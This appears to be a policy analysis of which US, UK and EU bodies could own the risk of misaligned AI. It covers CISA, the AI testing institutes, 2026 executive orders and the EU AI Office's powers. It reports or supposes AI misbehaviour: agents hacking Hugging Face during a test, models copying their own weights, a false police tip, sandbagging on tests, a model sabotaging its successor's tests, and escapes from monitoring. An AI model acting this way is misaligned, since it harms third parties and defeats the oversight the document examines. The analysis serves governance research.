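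The proposal mainly aims to protect AI companies and their suppliers from attack. It defines the sector to include model weights and the systems that developers use for evaluation and alignment, so CISA might help stop a spy from stealing a model or tampering with its tests. But designating the sector would not by itself let CISA inspect a developer or order it to stop a test. The benefit for misalignment would be indirect. If CISA's staff worked with OpenAI's security team every week, the team might be more willing to call them about a model's strange behaviour before anyone outside the company got hurt.

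Matt Hayden, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Johnson that he expected the government to cover the most advanced models eventually, but that trying to name a lead agency would cause a turf war. Commerce and the Treasury have had more prominent roles in AI under the Trump administration. This looks more like competition for the job than a regulatory commons, as do the turf battles Nathan and Hyams heard about.

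CISA seemed to be losing that competition in the autumn. In October, President Trump announced an AI task force that would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, which is much of what CISA normally does. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussions of the task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with operators without CISA.

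American cybersecurity agencies showed other signs of weakness. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in June officials were still discussing whether CISA should have access to Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in federal networks. Later that year, *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) called for clear federal accountability for the risks that autonomous AI poses to infrastructure. In November, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a leadership vacuum in American cybersecurity.

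CISA may have had an undisclosed role in the task force, and another president could restore its standing, so these events are weak evidence about whether a cybersecurity agency would be a good owner in principle. They do suggest that in late 2026 the White House did not see CISA as the natural leader on AI security, let alone on misalignment.

### What network defenders would miss

Cybersecurity agencies look for people or programs in systems they are not allowed to access. A hospital's AI agent that cancels referrals to shorten its waiting list has permission to change the appointments database, so it does not trigger an alert for unauthorised access. Security teams also look for employees who misuse legitimate access, usually by watching for unusual behaviour. This might catch an agent that suddenly deleted thousands of records, but it would be less likely to catch one that had behaved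 badly from its first day, because its bad behaviour would look normal.

Some harm involves no security breach. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police through a website that invites tips from the public. An agent that gave thousands of people subtly bad financial advice would not need to break into anything either.

Outside agencies have even more trouble seeing how a developer uses its own models internally. A model that secretly sabotaged the tests of its replacement would damage the integrity of the company's information, so the sabotage could arguably count as an incident under the American directive. But CISA would normally hear of it only if the company noticed and chose to report it. In the company's network traffic, the sabotage would look like the model's normal work of editing files.

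A cybersecurity agency has to rely on tests like the one in December to learn how dangerous a new model is. If a model hid its abilities or behaved well because it recognised the test, the agency would prepare for the wrong threat. Detecting such deception takes expertise in how models learn and reason, which network defenders rarely have.

Even replication can be hard to recognise. Air and colleagues point out that an agent copying itself produces visible signs, such as a transfer of about 119 gigabytes of weights and heavy use of a server's chips. But AI companies move files of that size every day, and the agents in the experiments transferred the weights by several methods. The companies that own the servers would probably see these signs before a government did.

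### Which tasks these agencies could own

Incident response is the task that best fits cybersecurity agencies. A government could make CISA or the NCSC responsible for leading the response to any AI agent that breaks into other people's systems or spreads beyond its developer's control. The agency's mission would change little, because its staff already respond to other intruders. The agency would need a way to reach developers at any hour, since the developer may be the only one able to switch the agent off. In the United States, it would also need to agree with the FBI on who takes charge when there is no suspect.

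Cybersecurity agencies could help detect rogue AI agents, but only those that have already reached somebody else's network. They would need developers to report escapes, because a victim's report may not show that the intruder acted without human direction. They can help assess how much damage a model could do, as the NCSC did by advising on AISI's network, but they are poorly placed to judge how likely a model is to attack without being told to.

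Cybersecurity agencies contribute to prevention mostly by making potential victims harder to attack. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix known flaws, but it can only advise most private companies. Patching would not have made OpenAI stop its test on 27 June.

An agency can fairly be held responsible only for what it controls. Congress could reasonably ask CISA's director why a rogue agent spread for a week after the first warning, but it would make less sense to ask why the developer trained the agent or why nobody examined it before it escaped.

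Premise 4, that no other body's mission covers misalignment, is therefore weaker, because cybersecurity agencies' missions can cover AI agents that break into computer systems. Making these agencies responsible for the rest of misalignment would probably have disappointing results, because it differs so much from their core task.

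## National AI testing institutes: expertise without enforcement power

Government institutes that test AI models are better placed than network defenders to judge whether a model is likely to attack without being told to. The two leading institutes are CAISI in the United States, which was renamed in autumn 2026, and AISI in Britain. Neither can order a developer to change, delay or withdraw a model.

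Some government agencies both study a risk and have authority over it. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and uses them to set national standards. The US National Weather Service, by contrast, forecasts hurricanes but cannot order evacuations. Governors and mayors do that, and voters will blame an official who ignores a forecast.

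Cilluffo and Sellers, Auburn University researchers who study threats to infrastructure, argue that warnings achieve little unless someone has the authority, resources and responsibility to act on them. A testing institute without enforcement powers could therefore still be useful if a body with those powers were waiting for its results.

### Three names for the American centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release.

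In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this change of term as the start of an era of "super intelligence". After the order, the centre received its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

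The 2025 change probably mattered more for misalignment than the latest one, because it came with a narrower list of priorities. The latest change seems to have altered little besides the wording. NIST's web page *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017 and revised the day after Trump's order, lists research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices, none of which involves enforcement.

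The centre was struggling by November 2026. The Associated Press found that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director was fired in April within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed.

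Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. This is plausible for an agency this small, but it would be easier to accept if the centre were still publishing. Without reports, nobody outside the government can tell whether the testers missed a danger or the White House ignored their warning.

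### What the order of June 2026 asked agencies to do

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the White House had to decide who should examine such models. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, floated a licensing system like the one for new medicines. The White House planned to issue a milder order on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute after technology executives and others objected.

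President Trump signed the order on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May. According to CSIS, the notable change was that the government would see powerful models up to 30 days early, instead of 90.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* divides the work among many agencies. These are the tasks of the five that matter most here.

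| Body | Tasks | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Lead a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software flaws and coordinates repairs | 30 days |
| | Help design a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and a voluntary scheme for sharing models | 60 days |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Advise on the clearinghouse | 30 days |
| | Help design the test and the scheme; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | 60 days |
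| CISA | Issue binding directives to protect civilian federal systems; expand AI-enabled defences; help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools | 30 days |
| | Help design the test and the scheme | 60 days |
| National Cyber Director | Advise on the directives, the clearinghouse and the choice of covered models | 30 to 60 days |
| NIST | Advise on the test and the scheme | 60 days |

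Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. If so, the developer can let officials examine the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order's section on the scheme cannot be used to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

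The order does not mention misalignment or loss of control. Its classified test measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". Its stated aims are to harden computer systems against external threats and to stop adversaries from stealing American technology. Its section on crime concerns people who use AI to break the law. The phrase "insider-risk" appears in a list of precautions for handling developers' models, not to describe the models themselves.

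Cyber testing has some value for misalignment, because a more capable model can do more damage if it misbehaves. But two equally skilled models would get the same score even if only one attacked targets without permission. The scheme also relies on a planned release to trigger an early look at a model, and the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no release date.

A companion memorandum on AI in national security is slightly more relevant to misalignment. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes work under the memorandum on evaluating AI systems and on the technical foundations of AI security, including robustness and control. The memorandum also gives the NSA a role in writing a joint strategy for managing AI risks. But it deals with AI used for national security, so it would not make the NSA responsible for what a commercial developer's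 agents do on the company's own servers.

NIST's small role surprised some observers, according to Horizon, because its testing centre already had a mandate to lead evaluations of abilities that matter for national security. Five major developers had already agreed to let the centre test their models, according to CSIS: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The order instead assigned an intelligence agency to decide which models to examine. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do this work.

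Personal influence may explain some of these choices. CSIS notes that the order gives the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a role in designating models, and sees this as a sign that politics took priority over technical expertise. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles had not usually been involved in everyday AI policy, but was receptive to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. It also describes a clash between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

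The Treasury's prominence fits fairly well with premise 1, that agencies act mainly on risks named in their mandate and mission, because protecting banks from cyber attacks was already part of the department's work. Horizon notes that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. Yet Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, well before the order gave him any task, which shows that an agency can move quickly on AI without new instructions. A finance ministry would have much less reason to act if a model quietly falsified its developer's safety tests.

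### The 18-day shutdown

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licences, the administration in effect imposed one on a single company. Rasser (2026) describes the events in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Amazon's chief executive told Bessent, and within about a day, on 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

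The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the rules on "deemed exports". Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. It is unclear whether the rules cover someone who only uses a model over the internet. When a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, according to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's legal authority.

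The known trigger was a risk of misuse, and the remedy was to keep the models from foreigners. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, so officials may have had other worries. But the power to restrict foreign access is poorly suited to misalignment, because a misaligned agent is no safer when an American runs it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a licence requirement for foreign users would have stopped that test only if it disrupted the company's work.

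The government also made little use of its testers in this episode. The Commerce Department contains both the testing centre and the bureau that administers export controls, so it had the expertise to check Amazon's finding and the power to act on it. Yet Rasser could not establish whether any third party had validated the finding before the letter was sent. He argues that the lack of a trusted process left public decisions dependent on one company's unchecked claims about another. He proposes a new review agency with powers set out in law. Several bills in Congress would create some kind of regulator.

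### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its other members FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, and CISA has no visible role in it.

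The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report should appear around February 2027. It is also supposed to prevent excessive regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

Its first steps included telling AI companies to report incidents and warning them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This instruction addresses misalignment more directly than anything in the June order, because the reports are meant to cover rogue behaviour by AI systems. If companies comply, the US government could learn of an incident before the people it harms do.

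The task force probably cannot make companies comply. A president cannot impose legal duties on private companies just by creating a task force, because those duties must be based on a statute. The task force's practical power therefore comes from its members' own agencies. Ferguson brings the most relevant power, since the FTC can order companies to file special reports. Clayton's office gathers intelligence on foreign AI, which gives it little authority over American companies.

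Companies may also hesitate to confide in the force, since they might reasonably worry about what officials like Michael would do with an embarrassing report. Earlier in the year, Michael had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" during a dispute over limits on the Pentagon's use of the company's models.

The force's two purposes are also in tension, because it has to keep America ahead in AI while investigating its dangers. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, until Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

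Trump has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks, according to the Associated Press. The council includes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Both know the industry well but have a large financial interest in it. The government's own testers have no such interest and would be an obvious source of evidence for both reports, but it is unclear whether anyone has asked them.

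### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce on advanced AI and became the AI Safety Institute that November. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants and a minister answers to Parliament for their work. AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, if the Associated Press's ratio is right.

The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name signalled more attention to crime and national security and less to matters such as bias. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute's parent department is therefore responsible both for attracting AI companies to Britain and for finding flaws in their models. This need not corrupt the research, but the institute may find it awkward to publish bad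 news about a government partner.

Unlike its American counterpart, AISI kept its work on loss of control when it changed its name. It tests whether models have the abilities they would need to escape, such as copying themselves to other computers. It also works on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. For example, a developer might use a weaker but trusted model to check everything a stronger one writes. AISI funds outside research through its Alignment Project.

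In 2026, AISI also published tests of how models tend to behave, including its September study of GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. These tests provide evidence about misalignment, which the American test of cyber abilities would not. The simulations don't show how often the model would make such attacks in real use, but no police force, consumer regulator or cybersecurity agency is known to have produced anything comparable.

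AISI has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model, enter a developer's premises, order a fix or stop a release. It sees unreleased models because their developers agree to show them. Anthropic, for instance, let AISI examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of misalignment before releasing it in September 2025, and described the findings in its report on the model. The company chose the model, set the timetable and could have declined.

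In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. By February 2026, the Labour government was saying only that it would legislate where evidence revealed serious gaps.

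This position is somewhat circular, because much of the evidence would have to come from AISI, which sees only what companies choose to show it. AISI could still find a serious gap in a model it has been invited to test, but it would struggle to find one in a prototype that a developer keeps to itself.

### Whether an institute is better off without power

The main argument against giving the institutes enforcement power is that developers would tell a regulator less. An engineer who shows a strange result to a visiting scientist may get useful advice, but if the scientist could fine the company, its lawyers would probably want to approve the conversation first. Britain has another reason for caution, because most leading developers are American and could respond to heavy demands by giving AISI less access or releasing models later in Britain.

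Aviation offers some support for this view. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. They are probably more candid with NASA than they would be with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. But the scheme also depends on the FAA, which gives pilots a reason to report by generally waiving penalties for accidental violations that they disclose in time. A similar promise would give AI developers little reason to report if they faced no penalties in the first place.

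Voluntary access also gives the institutes a reason to avoid antagonizing companies. METR acknowledged this pressure when it investigated OpenAI's agents, and a government institute that relies on invitations is in the same position. Even if it suppresses no findings, it might avoid asking for the records that a company least wants to share.

Developers sometimes want the institutes to be stronger. OpenAI, for example, urged American policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support. It may sincerely want competent outside testing, or it may prefer a civilian tester to an intelligence agency, or a tester that cannot stop a release. Whatever the reason, the request suggests that companies value the institutes' expertise, and some might keep cooperating with them if the government gave enforcement powers to another body.

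A testing institute could examine models and publish its findings, while a separate regulator had the power to demand access on its behalf and act on serious results, much as officials order evacuations based on weather forecasts. This seems better than either isolating the institutes or giving them enforcement power. However, the regulator could ignore or misunderstand the institute's findings. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring the regulator to reply publicly, within a fixed time, to any warning above an agreed level.

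The case against calling a powerless institute the risk owner is that an owner needs authority as well as accountability. It would be unfair to blame AISI for a disaster that it had predicted but could not prevent. Calling such an institute the owner might also be harmful, since ministers could point to its existence as proof that the problem was under control.

### How the institutes perform the five tasks

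| Task | Britain's AISI | America's CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Partly: it can find misalignment in models that developers share | Weakly: it tests shared models, mainly for cyber and weapons risks |
| Assessing | Yes: it studies both dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour | Partly: it can assess abilities but has stopped publishing |
| Preventing | No: it gives advice and funds research but cannot set or enforce rules | No: it helps write voluntary standards |
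| Responding | No: it can advise others but cannot make a developer stop a model | No: it has no known role in incidents |
| Answering for the result | Partly: a minister answers for its research, but not for harm from misaligned models | No: it has no permanent director and an informal line to the White House |

AISI is a fairly clear counterexample to premise 4, that no other body's mission covers misalignment. Its staff can study a model without first finding a criminal, a foreign enemy or an injured customer, and they took up misalignment without a disaster forcing them to. In Britain, AISI has part of the job but lacks the power to do the rest.

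The American position is worse. Giving CAISI legal powers would not be enough, because it has too few people to supervise several large developers and its priorities since 2025 have centred on cyber attacks and weapons. Congress would also have to widen the centre's mission, pay for more staff and protect its findings from political interference.

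## The EU AI Office and its mandate over systemic risk

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for examining advanced AI models and has the power to act on what it finds. It enforces the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. When its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. The Office is therefore the strongest counterexample to premise 4, that no other body's mission covers misalignment. Its main weakness is that the Act regulates products, while some of the most worrying misalignment could occur in models that nobody sells.

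### From systemic risk to misalignment

The Act's rules for the most capable models concern "systemic risk". Article 3(65), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model and their customers.

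This definition can cover misalignment because it does not require a criminal, an enemy or a defective product. *Recital 110* in the Act's preamble makes the link almost explicit by referring to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret a law's articles.

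Much misalignment falls outside the definition of systemic risk. If one hospital's agent cancels referrals to shorten the waiting list, the harm is probably too local. The harm might count as systemic if hundreds of hospitals used agents built on the same model and all the agents did this.

Small models may also escape the rules. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the model's parameters by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself to another server in a third of Air and colleagues' attempts, has 27 billion parameters. To reach the threshold, its developer would have needed about 62 trillion tokens:

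10^25 / (6 × 27 × 10^9) ≈ 6.2 × 10^13

The developer, Alibaba, trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so this one may well fall short. The Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, but the Commission would first have to notice that the model was dangerous.

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the models' development, release or use. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models and their hardware against cyber attacks. According to guidance from the European Commission, the rules for general-purpose models also apply to AI agents.

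### What the Office can make a developer do

The Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, which must entrust the work to the AI Office.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | Only the Commission supervises and enforces the rules for general-purpose models | National authorities can ask it to act |
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model | The panel must have reason to suspect a concrete risk in the EU, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
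| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and its source code | The information supplied was insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For mitigation, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
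| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that access to a model can include the weights, the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make a developer switch off its logging during an evaluation, so that the developer cannot see which tests officials are running. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement.

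These powers have an odd gap. Article 93 lets the Commission require developers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and legal representatives in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55, which sets out duties on systemic risk. If a developer neglected those duties, the Commission could order mitigation only after evaluating the model. Otherwise, it would have to restrict the model or fine the developer.

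EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a delay to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The Office now also supervises AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms. The legislators did not change the definition of systemic risk, the duties in Article 55 or the powers in Articles 90 to 93.

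### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 55 does not explain how to assess a risk such as loss of control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the details. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It lists misalignment with human intent or values among the possible sources of loss of control. As Stix and colleagues point out, the Code's definition does not imply that the loss is irreversible, so an agent that escaped for a week could count.

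A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit these risks, and sends it to the AI Office. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk. For example, a developer might place a model in a dangerous tier if the model can switch off its own monitoring in a test without anyone noticing.

For each model, the signatory works out how people might lose control of it, tests its capabilities and tendencies, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The signatory normally also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified.

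The signatory then compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for anything the tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again. Before release, it gives the AI Office a report that justifies its decision. The report must also describe how the signatory uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, uses in which a misaligned model could do hidden damage.

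The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A signatory has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for most other serious harm.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went further than the Act. Article 55 binds developers whether or not they sign. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means, which probably takes more work and leaves it less sure of what officials will accept.

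Signing a code doesn't prove that a developer complies with the Act, either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory is following the law. Developers also generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

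### The Office's record since August 2026

Before August, the Office could only ask for access to models. In the spring, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to share Mythos, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. Since August, a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out.

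Earlier in the year, the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July, it announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). Even if all 38 worked on safety, the Office's safety staff would total only about 80. The Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser.

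The first reported use of the new powers came by early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes requests to selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the recipients, but said some developers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

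In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents, but that it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape, which directly concerns what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack.

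The Office's 60-member scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed loss-of-control incidents, whether people will still be able to monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, so the Office can consult professional misalignment researchers.

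This is a fairly quick start, and the inquiries address misalignment more directly than anything the US government is known to have done. But there appears to be no public record yet of a fine, a compulsory model evaluation or an order to restrict a model.

The reporting duty has worked less well. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in before the public knew, but it filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv in September and said the Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

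The Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. If an agent broke out of its test environment but was caught before it damaged anything, the incident would be valuable evidence of misalignment but might not meet the definition.

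### A misaligned model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer in San Francisco sells a chatbot in the EU and trains a stronger model that only its own researchers use. The stronger model sabotages the tests of its replacement, like the hidden model in the earlier example. This time the researchers discover the sabotage, but nobody outside the company knows about it.

The Act's definition of systemic risk would probably cover a misaligned model that corrupts the testing of its successors. Such a model could foreseeably endanger public safety, and a model this capable would be well above the training threshold. The successors may be released, which would weaken any argument by the developer that the risk cannot spread to other companies while the original model is used only internally. Being based in California does not exempt the developer, because the Act applies to foreign companies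 that place models on the EU market.

It is much less clear whether the Act applies to this model, which the developer has not placed on the EU market. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but only if that use is in the EU. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or goes into service, and Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

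Recital 97 gives mixed guidance on models used only internally. The version published by Mishcon de Reya exempts a developer from its duties when it uses a model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

Apollo Research concludes that internal models are "not obviously" within the scope of the Act, whereas California's SB 53 expressly mentions internal deployment. But Apollo finds four possible readings of the Act that would cover internal models. One is that a developer puts a system into service in the EU if it makes the system available for its own use there. If the company in this example had researchers in Dublin who used the model, the Commission's case would be much stronger.

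The model's tasks also matter. If it writes code for the chatbot that Europeans use, the company could hardly claim that this work is unrelated to its product. The exemption for scientific research would be difficult to use too, since Apollo Research reads it as covering only models trained and used solely for scientific research, and a model that helps build commercial products has another purpose.

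The Act therefore plausibly covers a model that employees use every day to develop products, and probably doesn't cover one that is still being tested. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Constantin reports that lawyers quoted in the press argue that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Office's authority. The Commission could answer that a prototype built on a model already on the market is a version of that model, since its guidelines treat a model's later development as part of the same life cycle. EU courts have not yet decided the question.

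Even if the Act applies, the company may not have to report what its researchers found. No one has died and no property has been seriously harmed, so this is not a serious incident under the Act. The Office would probably learn of the problem only from an insider, who could use its confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI developers. The Office could treat such a warning as a possible breach of Article 55 and demand the test results, while police, a security service or the US Federal Trade Commission would have no obvious reason to follow it up.

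The scientific panel could also act on a warning, if it received one, by issuing an alert. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that an alert needs the support of a simple majority of members and allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and require measures.

The Commission's remedies are poorly suited to this case. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these measures have no effect on a model that nobody sells. It would instead have to evaluate the model and then order mitigation, perhaps by telling the company to keep the model away from safety tests. It could not send inspectors to San Francisco to check that the company obeyed. Its leverage would be the company's wish to keep selling in Europe and the threat of a fine, which could reach €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion.

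### Objections to the Office as an owner

Critics could say that the Commission is stretching a product-safety law beyond its purpose. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation, and such laws mostly concern what companies sell. The section on systemic risk fits this description less well, since Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* also calls for evaluations before a model first reaches the market. Other product laws also cover development. For example, regulators have to approve clinical trials of new medicines because the trials themselves can hurt people. The objection is therefore a good reason to amend the Act so that it clearly covers testing and internal use, but a weaker reason to give the job to another body.

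Staffing is a more immediate problem. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. METR's team spent six days investigating only part of the Hugging Face attack, which gives an idea of the workload.

The Office can hire independent experts. Before appointing them, the Commission has to consider whether they had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest, but it could rule out some of the most experienced people, because developers are the main customers for this kind of testing.

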